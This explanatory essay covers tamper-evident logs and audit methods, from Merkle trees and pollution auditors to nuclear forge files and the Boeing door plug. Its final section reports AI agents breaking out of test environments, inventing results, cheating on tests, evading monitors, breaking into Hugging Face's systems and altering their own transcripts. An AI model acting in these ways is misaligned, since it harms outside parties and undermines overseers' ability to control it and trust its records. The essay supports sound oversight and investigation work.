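Their design uses hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two files with the same hash. An inspector who writes down the hash of a pressure file in March can calculate it again in October. If the two hashes match, the file has not changed.

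Keeping a separate hash for every file would be tedious, so the firm can link them in a hash chain. Let H stand for the hash function and let the valve maker's first four pressure files be r1, r2, r3 and r4. The bench computer calculates:

- c1 = H(r1)
- c2 = H(c1, r2)
- c3 = H(c2, r3)
- c4 = H(c3, r4)

The inspector needs to keep only c4. If a technician later changes r2, then c2 changes, which changes c3 and then c4. Deleting r2 or swapping it with r3 has the same effect. The technician could recalculate the whole chain from the altered files. The new chain would be internally consistent, but its last hash would not match the one in the inspector's notebook. The method therefore works only if someone outside the firm holds an earlier hash.

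A chain becomes slow to check as it grows. To show that r2 is in the log, the firm has to let the inspector recalculate every later link. Crosby and Wallach estimate that a proof for a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes. With their own design, which arranges the hashes in a tree, the proof took 3 kilobytes.

### A tree with four records

To build a Merkle tree, the computer hashes each of the four pressure files, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains.

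| Hash | Calculated from |
|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | Pressure files r1, r2, r3 and r4, one hash each |
| AB | A and B |
| CD | C and D |
| Root | AB and CD |

The root depends on every file, so the inspector keeps only the root. In October they want to know whether the file that the firm shows them as r3 is the one that was in the log in March. The firm gives them the file and two hashes, D and AB. The inspector makes three calculations:

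1. They hash the file to get C.
2. They combine C with D to get CD.
3. They combine AB with CD and compare the result with the root in their notebook.

If the results match, r3 was in the log and has not changed. This check is called an inclusion proof. The firm doesn't have to show the inspector any of the other files, which helps when they contain trade secrets. The proof is also short. Doubling the log adds only one hash, so a log of a million records needs about 20.

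The inspector may also want to know whether a growing log still contains everything it held before. Suppose the log had only r1 and r2 on Monday, and the inspector wrote down its root, AB. By Friday the firm has added r3 and r4, published a new root, and given the inspector the hash CD. The inspector combines Monday's AB with CD and checks that the result equals Friday's root. This is a consistency proof, and it shows that the firm only added records. If the firm had altered r2 on Wednesday, Friday's root would be computed from a different AB, and the firm could not find any hash that combines with Monday's AB to give Friday's root.

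The proof takes a little more work when the old log doesn't fill a complete branch. With three records, the old root combines AB with C, so the firm supplies AB, C and D. The inspector combines AB with C to rebuild the old root, then combines AB with the hash of C and D to rebuild the new one, and checks that both match the recorded roots.

Crosby and Wallach's test version of the method added 1,750 entries a second on a single processor core, which is fast enough for most laboratories and factories. They also described a way to delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that no others were deleted, which would suit a firm that is allowed to destroy its records after a set number of years.

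### Website certificates and the people who check them

Certificate Transparency, a system that protects web users from impostor sites, uses these proofs on a large scale. A certificate is a statement, signed by a company called a certification authority, that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular website. Browsers rely on certificates to recognise sites such as a bank's. If a certification authority gives a criminal a certificate for the bank's address, by mistake or after a break-in, the bank might never find out.

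*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs to which certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue. Each log is a Merkle tree, and its operator returns a signed and dated receipt for every entry. A website's owner can watch the logs for certificates that it did not order. Anyone who has a receipt can ask the operator to prove that the entry is in the log, and an operator who cannot do so has broken the rules. The logs do not stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, but they make it much harder to do so secretly.

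A dishonest operator could show one version of the log to the bank and another to everyone else, and each version would pass its own proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot rule this out, so users still have to trust the operator to some extent. Crosby and Wallach propose that the people who check a log compare the roots they have received, or that the operator publish each root where everybody can see it. They add that a log nobody examines gives no protection. It would help if the valve maker sent each day's root to both the regulator and a large customer.

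Holding a root doesn't preserve the records. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) describes how Let's Encrypt, a certification authority, planned to shut down its older-format logs in February 2026. That was an orderly move to newer logs, but a firm under investigation could shut down its server to hide evidence. The inspector could then show that the firm had failed to produce a log it once had, but could not recover the files from the root, so someone outside the firm needs to hold a full copy.

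### Events that never reach the log

Proof that an entry is unaltered doesn't establish that it was true when the firm recorded it. If a technician types 150 bar for a valve that only held 132, every later proof will confirm only that the entry is still 150. Ranbaxy could have put its false test dates in a Merkle tree on the day it wrote them, and an inspector checking the log would have found no alterations.

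The proofs also don't show that the firm entered every event. A technician who retests a leaking valve could log only the pass. Certificate Transparency deals with omissions through the browser, which can refuse any certificate without a receipt from a log. The customer then can't use a certificate that the authority left out. Valve customers could likewise refuse any valve without a logged test, but this would only force the firm to log one pass for each valve. The firm could still leave out Monday's failed test. An AI developer that sealed its evaluation logs could leave out failed runs in the same way.

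The risk is smaller if people can't choose which tests are recorded. The bench computer could number each test when the pressure starts to rise, then send the number and a hash of the finished file to an outside server without the technician's approval. If test 213 never arrived, the inspector would see the gap and ask about it. But there would be no gap if the technician had first tested the valve on an old bench with no computer.

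## 2009 to 2025: what experiments and failures showed about checking records

A tamper-evident log does not stop someone from entering a made-up reading. In 2009, four economists began an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat on how to get people to record true readings.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gas, and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

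The court's safeguards required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years and barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing an inaccurate report could lose the right to work. But hardly anyone checked. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while the work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking the measurements. Hardik Shah, an official at the board, told Harvard Kennedy School (2016) that staff had a "gut feeling" about some auditors "but we had no proof".

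The researchers and the board put all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into a trial. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
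- Staff from engineering colleges went back to the plants to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same spot.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

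Auditors knew that a fifth of their readings would be repeated but not which ones. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year. If it had invented readings at all 15 and the colleges had chosen one plant in five to revisit, the chance of at least one repeat visit would have been about 96 percent under the sampling formula for false files.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect anyone's pay. This let the researchers compare what the auditors had reported with what the colleges measured, under both sets of rules. These figures are approximate and combine eight pollutants.

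| | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Repeat measurements within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85 percent | 56 percent | 29 points |
| New system | 67 percent | 62 percent | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proves little about an auditor, but chance would push readings in both directions. Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, which may explain part of the gap. But that cannot easily explain why, under the old system, auditors placed 73 percent of readings for soot and dust from boiler chimneys in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19 percent. Under the new system, the auditors' share in that band fell to 39 percent, still well above the 14 percent the colleges found, so auditors were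 probably still inventing some readings.

In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both systems. They reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. These firms had therefore been able to measure pollution all along, and the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the new scheme.

### Did the plants get cleaner?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. A standard deviation measures how much plants differ from one another, and these plants differed widely. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, 0.21 standard deviations is about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

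Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, reports a 28 percent cut in emissions of "air and water pollutants", which suggests a broader effect than the paper found. The estimate also depends partly on several very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they had other evidence that the extreme readings were real.

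The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters and most of them remained over the limit. This fits how the board punished plants. When it acted against a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 percent of cases. For plants less than one and a half times over, it did so in under 10 percent of cases, so an honest report carried little risk for a plant slightly over the limit.

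### What the trial could isolate

Because the researchers chose plants for the new system at random, they could be confident that the package as a whole changed the reports. They could not tell which parts caused the change, since every plant in the new system received all of them. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some parts would work alone. Without repeat measurements, for example, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant.

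The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it began a year later than the rest. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at that point, while reports under the old system stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing, and any other change that affected only the new system in early 2010 could have caused the same jump. The evidence that the repeat visits helped is weaker. During the late survey, auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked began to report more accurately at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those reports too.

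A regulator that adopts only some of the parts, as Gujarat's did, cannot count on the 80 percent. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the board introduced set fees and random assignment in 2015, but by 2019 it had not started the on-site rechecks, and its officials were still examining the auditors' reports themselves. The officials gave 3ie no reason, but 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of the existing auditors.

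India has since written random assignment into national rules, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. The rules took effect on 29 August 2025 (Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). At the end of December, the environment ministry was still choosing an agency to run the scheme, so it is too early to know how well the rules work.

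The colleges' repeat visits could correct false readings, but they could not make up for missing reports. In any year about 30 percent of the plants filed no audit report under either system, and the researchers suspected that these included some of the dirtiest plants under the old system.

Duflo and colleagues believe that the same conflict of interest exists wherever a firm hires its own auditor, which would include AI companies that pay their evaluators. They are more cautious about whether the same remedy would work elsewhere. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again in an afternoon, but many records describe events that nobody can repeat.

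### Checking trial data against patients' files

In a clinical trial, a nurse writes a patient's blood pressure in the medical file, and someone at the clinic later types it into an electronic form for the drug company. The company has traditionally sent a monitor to compare the form with the file, often for every entry, which the industry calls source data verification. It is the same check as tracing a line in the valve maker's report back to its pressure file, but on a much larger scale. Site visits built around it can account for up to a quarter of a trial's cost.

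*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) measured what the companies got for that money, using the electronic records of 1,168 completed trials by 53 sponsors. The records did not always give the reason for a correction, so the researchers attributed a correction to a source check if it followed a monitor's query, or if it came soon after a check and no other reviewer had raised a question.

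By this count, all methods together changed 3.7 percent of the data in the median trial. Source checks accounted for 1.1 points, automatic software checks, such as a warning about an impossible date, for 1.4, and other reviewers for 1.2. Some of the errors that monitors corrected might have been found anyway.

The visits looked more useful for finding things that nobody had entered. In the median trial, clinics added 7.5 percent of all adverse events (harmful or unwanted medical events during the trial) within a day of a source check and 11.8 percent within a week. For serious events, the figures were 1.7 and 3.6 percent. Some of these entries were probably just late. But a reviewer at headquarters can easily spot a missing blood test, because the trial plan requires one, but can't tell from an empty form that a patient had a migraine. A monitor who reads the medical file can find the migraine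 and ask why it isn't on the form. This forward check, from the original to the report, tests completeness.

Sheetz and colleagues concluded that source checks have a negligible effect on data quality. Most of them worked for drug companies that had already argued for fewer checks, and the rest worked for Medidata, which sells trial software and supplied the data. These affiliations are no reason to doubt the counts, but "negligible" is a judgment about which errors matter, and the data did not distinguish important values from trivial ones. In a trial with a million entries, a 1.1 percent correction rate would mean 11,000 corrections. Clinic staff also knew that a monitor would visit. Gujarat's auditors wrote more accurate reports when they expected someone to check them, and clinic staff may also have been more accurate for that reason, so the error rate may be higher without checks.

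A later paper, *Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials* (Andersen, Byrjalsen and colleagues, 2015), compared complete and partial checking more directly. In three large trials, monitors had checked some patients' data completely and others' only in part. After the trials ended, the researchers compared all the data with the sources again and found errors in 0.27 percent of values for the completely checked patients and 0.53 percent for the others. Complete checking roughly halved the error rate, but monitors had to check nearly 400 extra values to avoid each error. Some errors remained even then, because people who compare numbers all day overlook things.

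Many companies now use targeted checks, which concentrate on data that matter for safety or the trial's main result. Another option is to check a sample from each batch of data and go through the whole batch only if the sample has too many errors. *Efficient Source Data Verification Using Statistical Acceptance Sampling* (2016) found in a computer simulation that this could save a great deal of work and keep errors at an acceptable level. However, a simulation includes only the kinds of errors that its programmer thought of.

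### Why matching records say little about fraud

Source checks measure how accurately people copy, so a doctor who invents a blood pressure and enters it in both documents will pass. A clinic that invents all its patients could have a lower error rate than an honest one. *Source data verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (2024), a review of the research, says that checking against a fallible source cannot guarantee good data, and that people were wrong to assume that verified data were correct.

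Sheetz and colleagues cite earlier work which found that statistical comparisons detect falsified data better. An analyst at headquarters compares all the clinics and looks for one with odd numbers. People who invent blood pressures tend to vary them too little or to favour certain final digits. Nearly three quarters of the Gujarat auditors' chimney readings fell just below the limit, a pattern of this kind that the pollution board could have noticed from the reports alone. The board would still have needed the repeat measurements to rule out an innocent explanation, such as plants that cleaned their smoke just enough to comply.

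Statistical checks work best when there are many comparable numbers, but a reactor vessel has only one manufacturing file. An investigator who doubts that file needs something else to compare it with. Investigators at a French steelworks used the firm's own archive.

### Creusot Forge and its marked files

Creusot Forge, a Burgundy plant owned by the French nuclear company Areva, made heavy steel parts for nuclear reactors, including sections of reactor vessels and steam generators. For each part, the forge compiled a file with the manufacturing steps and test results. EDF, which runs France's nuclear plants, and ASN, the French nuclear regulator, relied on these files.

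The first sign of trouble came in 2014, when tests connected with the new Flamanville reactor found zones in the vessel's top and bottom with too much carbon, which makes steel less tough. ASN told Areva to review the quality of the forge's work. Areva's first review went back only to 2010, and ASN called it "relatively superficial", according to Nuclear Engineering International. At the end of 2015 ASN told the company to go back to at least 2004.

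This time the company found much more. On 25 April 2016 Areva told ASN about irregularities in the records of some 400 parts made since 1965, about fifty of which appeared to be in service in French plants. The files contained inconsistencies, changes and omissions in manufacturing details or test results. Staff had drawn two bars on many of them, and French officials came to call these the "barred files". Staff seem to have used the bars to show colleagues that the forge had information about the part that the customer lacked. ASN's *Irregularities detected in Areva's Creusot Forge plant* (2016) confirms that in some cases the forge had kept test or manufacturing information from both the customer and the regulator.

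One of the most serious cases involved a steam generator at the Fessenheim plant. The forge had made part of the generator's shell by a different method from the one described in the file it submitted for approval. ASN suspended the generator's certificate in July 2016, and the reactor stayed shut until 2018.

Investigators could prove this sort of concealment by comparing the customer's copy of a record with the version the forge had kept. The customer's copy alone might have looked consistent, and a source check against it would have found no errors. The forge may have kept its own version because its engineers needed to know what they had made. That version gave investigators a second set of originals, which IBT's inspectors had lacked for many of the rat weights.

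### Reading every page

The bars were a convenient guide, but only to files that someone at the forge had chosen to mark. By 2017 the first investigations had found 89 irregularities affecting EDF's operating reactors. ASN had EDF extend the review to every file for parts forged at Le Creusot, as described in ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017). Areva's own review covered about 6,000 nuclear files from 1965 to 2013, according to a news report by De Clercq. An official later told a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the reviewers had gone through every page.

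ASN used the reactors' schedules to enforce the work. EDF had to submit the results for each reactor at least two months before restarting it after refuelling. Like the FDA's policy on fraudulent drug applications, this put the burden on the company, which would lose money every day a reactor stood idle.

The reviewers worked for the industry whose files they were reading, so in late 2016 inspectors from the United States, Britain, Canada, China and Finland joined ASN at the forge for a week to examine the review method (ASN's *Multinational inspection of AREVA NP in its Creusot Forge plant*). The inspection company Apave also audited the forge, but it could not reach an overall conclusion about the forge's work from before 2010. The Paris prosecutor opened an investigation in December 2016.

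As with naproxen, a false file did not mean the product was dangerous. ASN examined the 23 most worrying cases and found that 21 did not cast doubt on the safety of the part (Dalton, 2016, *Majority Of Most Significant Le Creusot Cases Do Not Pose Safety Challenges*). Framatome, which took over the forge, eventually finished listing the deviations in all 1,925 files for French plants. It said none of the deviations assessed so far made a part unfit for use (World Nuclear News, *Review of Le Creusot records passes milestone*). Framatome had an interest in that result, but it had to submit the evidence to EDF and ASN.

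ASN set conditions for the forge to resume making nuclear parts and promised closer oversight afterwards. After an inspection, ASN recorded that by 2017 the forge's quality department answered to the quality department of the wider business instead of only to local managers, and that a new unit dealt with deviations. The regulator also set up a channel for workers to report suspected fraud. The channel may help more than another review of files, because for decades the forge's workers were the people most likely to know what the two bars meant.

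### A door plug with no removal record

On 5 January 2024, a few minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon, a panel blew out of the plane, a Boeing 737 MAX 9. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening for an emergency exit that some airlines do not need. The passengers nearest the hole survived, and the crew landed the plane safely.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published a preliminary report a month later. Four bolts should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards and out of its frame. The investigators recovered the plug and found that the bolt holes had none of the damage that bolts would have caused by tearing out. They concluded that the bolts had been missing before the flight, which took place ten weeks after Boeing delivered the aircraft.

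The investigators then worked out when the bolts had come off. A supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had built the fuselage in Kansas and shipped it to Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle. On 1 September 2023 staff there recorded five damaged rivets beside the plug. To replace them, workers had to take out the bolts and open the plug. Boeing's procedures required a removal record for this work, which would have listed the parts to put back and led to an inspection of the closed plug, but nobody made one. The factory's system contained a record of the rivet repair but no sign that anyone had touched the plug.

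The NTSB asked Boeing for the documents on the removal and the names of the people who had done the work. On 6 March 2024, two months after the accident, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told a Senate committee that the board still had neither. Boeing replied that it had supplied some names early on. It soon gave the board a full list of the door team, and said it had searched for the removal record and believed nobody had created it.

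Investigators had also asked for security video from the factory. Homendy wrote to the senators on 13 March that Boeing had overwritten it and that the board still did not know who had opened the plug. Boeing said that it normally kept such video for 30 days. The repair took place in September, so the footage was gone long before the accident. There is no need to suspect a cover-up, but investigators still could not use the video to identify who had opened the plug.

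At Creusot, the reviewers could expose a false file because a truer one existed. At Renton, nobody had made an entry, so there was no file to compare and an audit trail would not have helped. The NTSB had to reconstruct the event from traces that people had left for other reasons. The rivet record showed that the plug must have been open, and the undamaged holes showed that the bolts were absent in flight. The best evidence was a photograph that Boeing employees had attached to a text message about the next job on the aircraft. It shows the plug closed, the new rivets in place, and three of the four bolt positions empty, with the fourth covered by insulation.

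The photograph was luck, but an inspector could have used the rivet record to find the problem before the accident. They would list every repair that requires opening the plug, then ask for the matching removal records. A repair without one would stand out, even though every document in the factory was accurate. The inspector would need to know how the aircraft is assembled, because the rivet record would contain nothing about the bolts.

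### What the FAA had missed

After the accident, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers, spent six weeks auditing Boeing and Spirit. In March 2024 it announced that it had found multiple cases in which the companies had allegedly broken quality rules, including rules on manufacturing process control and parts handling. The New York Times reported that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 checks and Spirit 7 of 13. These results suggest that the door plug failure was not just one shift's carelessness, although they are not overall failure rates, because the inspectors had chosen what to check.

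In June 2025 the NTSB reached a similar conclusion. It blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to give its workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the parts-removal procedure consistently. It also found that the FAA had contributed, because the agency's surveillance and audit planning had failed to identify repeated problems with that procedure and make sure that Boeing fixed them. The board could not recover the missing removal record, but the earlier failures had left records, and the FAA could have asked whether Boeing's corrective actions had worked.

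## May to August 2026: outsiders read AI developers' internal records

The FAA can audit Boeing because US law gives it that power. In 2025, METR used documents to review OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b. It saw far more of AI developers' internal material in 2026, but only because the companies agreed to show it.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied the harm AI agents could do inside the companies that build them. Agents are models that carry out a task by taking a long series of actions on a computer. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used those models. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs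 without any human's knowledge or permission. It thought they could not hide a large one if the company actively investigated.

For one part of the study, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* describes the job as pretending to be an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and trying to get away with such a deployment. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so it thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same. METR tested the monitors itself and did not have to rely on Anthropic's description of them.

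METR had less control over its evidence on past misbehaviour. The report documents 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of a test environment or inventing results. Some came from the companies' public documents, some from private reports to METR, and some from METR's own tests. For the incidents from the companies, METR depended on each company to notice and report them. Because the 44 incidents were not drawn from a population list, they can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave.

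A company also cannot report problems it has not noticed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in May, the month METR published its report, OpenAI's agents were using an improvised message board to share ways of cheating on tests, and staff did not notice for weeks. This incident probably came too late to affect METR's report, but the report could have missed a similar earlier one if staff had not noticed it.

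METR wrote a private report for each company before it published the joint one. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but "had no editorial control", in METR's words as reproduced by Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. A company could therefore withhold embarrassing non-public evidence but could not make METR change its conclusions, so readers may not see all the evidence behind them. Even so, METR had more freedom than in its October 2025 review of gpt-oss-120b, when it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its whole post to OpenAI for review and approval (METR, 2025).

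METR was also willing to publicly criticise the reasoning of a company that had shown it confidential material. Anthropic had argued in a February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public documents, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

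### The Hugging Face incident and the terms of access

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible to solve as intended. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

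Later that month METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to open the worst ones to investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them in depth. The investigations would establish what the agents did and why, and trace the behaviour to the model's training. METR also suggested retraining models without parts of the training data to see which parts caused the behaviour.

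On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrower inquiry. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the inquiry's terms and results. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The table compares their access with what METR had called for.

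| What METR called for in July | What the three investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased research model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, which OpenAI copied for them |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
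| Searches of the training data | None, because the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on OpenAI's premises |

OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the unreleased model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That may have been sensible for security, but it meant nobody outside the company could rerun the model to see whether it would do the same thing.

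The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement listed seven questions, covering what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last of these. The agreement excluded all other questions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had spread and how good the company's own investigation was.

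OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. On the first page, the investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. Some of the cuts still affect how far anyone can check the results. The private version contained over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version. The investigators also first calculated that technical resets had erased 7.5 percent of the agents' activity after they found the message board. They then lowered the estimate to 3 or 4 percent, and OpenAI removed their explanation for the change.

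### One hundred messages

On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, the investigators worked with records OpenAI had selected. They started with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, the full board. OpenAI's staff had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. The investigators did not know what this search had missed, and they wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

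They tested the selection of transcripts on their second visit, on 5 and 6 August. An agent had written each message on the board, and that agent's transcript should have shown it doing so. They drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for the writers. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face. The search found the writers of only three of these, and OpenAI later found six by searching harder. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

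The same forward check would have exposed the twelve missing pressure tests at the valve maker. It worked here because there were two separate records of the same events, the messages the agents had written and the transcripts OpenAI's software had recorded. If the investigators had read only the 285 transcripts they had, they might have found a consistent story and never learned that most of the attack was not in them. The result doesn't suggest that OpenAI hid the rest, since a keyword search can easily miss that much.

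For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI selected transcripts with a simpler rule that the investigators could understand and check. It took every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that came from the two models involved and contained the message board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, or about 1,300 with the earlier ones. The investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six to an agent but not to a particular action. They could not trace the last one.

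Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95 percent of the messages. They estimated that the transcripts captured less of the activity, a bit over 90 percent, because many had gaps or stopped early. Both estimates are uncertain because they come from a sample of 100 messages. At the 95 percent confidence used earlier for clean samples, the one untraced message means that agents outside the set could have written almost 5 percent of all messages, and the seven messages not matched to an action mean that up to about 13 percent of actions could be missing.

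The sample also left out about 6,000 files that agents had posted. It could not reveal an agent that joined the attack without using the board, because that agent would have left no message to sample. The investigators knew that agents had exchanged some information elsewhere, including on an earlier board and outside websites. They searched the transcripts for such exchanges and judged that these were a small minority.

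The investigators also checked the board itself. The copy held about 20 million entries, far more than the number of messages, because agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators worked with the 1.2 million entries that began with two letters the agents used to mark their messages. With an OpenAI researcher, they examined the other 18.8 million and saw nothing that looked like deliberate communication. Without this step, messages in an unusual format could have been missing from the population list.

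On 3 August the investigators proposed collecting a larger set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to do so because assembling the data would have taken substantial time. It collected the larger set after the investigators noted in their next draft that the transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the attack. OpenAI might have supplied the data anyway, but the order of events suggests that the investigators' candour helped. A company that wants a convincing outside report has a reason to fill a gap that the report would otherwise describe to the public.

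### Could anyone have changed the records?

OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but they could not access OpenAI's systems to compare the copies with the originals.

The transcripts also lacked a basic feature of a good electronic record, the time of each action. They gave only an approximate start and end time for each run, and OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct the times in between with the time and computing power available. The investigators worked them out from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the rest. To test the method, they hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the typical error was 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions,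 and the estimates were within a few minutes. This was accurate enough to put the main events in order, but inspectors should not have to estimate times that a computer could have recorded.

One set of original records no longer existed. Agents had already been leaving messages in the same internal software store in June. On 4 July their traffic caused an outage, and the next day OpenAI began a security investigation. On 6 July it replaced the store with a fresh installation, erasing all the earlier messages. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, describes the loss as a side effect of rebuilding the service. There is no evidence that OpenAI meant to erase the messages, but a copy made on 5 July would have saved them. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the erasure. For the rest of the period from 26 June to 6 July, they had OpenAI's attestation that they were not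 missing any critical steps.

The later board survived, but OpenAI did not copy it until 20 July. By 19 July agents had gained administrator powers over the computers hosting it, so they may have been able to edit or delete messages before OpenAI copied the board. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any important way. They had seen agents try to delete messages and fail, and agents had little reason to do it. But Wijk and colleagues said they could not rule it out, because they had no transcripts from the days after 13 July, when an attempt was most likely to succeed.

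The 100 traced messages were drawn from the board, so the trace could not show whether other messages had been deleted. To check that, an inspector would have to pick actions in the transcripts that posted a message and look for the message on the board. The investigators compiled a partial list of messages from the transcripts, which had about 110,000 entries, compared with some 70,000 messages and files on the board. They attributed most of the difference to agents' failed attempts to post, and some to double counting. Separating the failed posts from any deleted ones would take more work. If OpenAI had sent a fingerprint of the board to an outsider each day, as in a tamper-evident log, the investigators could have compared the copy of the board with the fingerprint from 13 July.

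The agents had also altered entries in over 7 percent of the transcripts, though the changes were small and easy to spot. The investigators looked for subtler changes and found none, but a successful alteration might leave no trace. Unlike the valve maker, whose valves cannot edit their own pressure files, an AI developer needs to store its evaluation logs where the model under test cannot access them.

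### A reader that had taken part

Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Three people could not read 1,300 of them in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI let them use at very high speed. Copies of the same model made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or deleting messages. Other copies of the model then analysed the passages it had marked and wrote up the results in well over a thousand pages. The investigators read selected passages themselves and checked what they could. For at least three of the twelve searches, they did not have time to read much of the analysis.

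They found many mistakes. One copy of the model left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the entries that agents had altered, and a later search for those entries still missed some known cases. In terms of the sampling formulas for false files, the investigators covered nearly all the files, but their chance of recognising a bad one was unknown. Since the same model read all the files, it may have missed the same kind of evidence each time.

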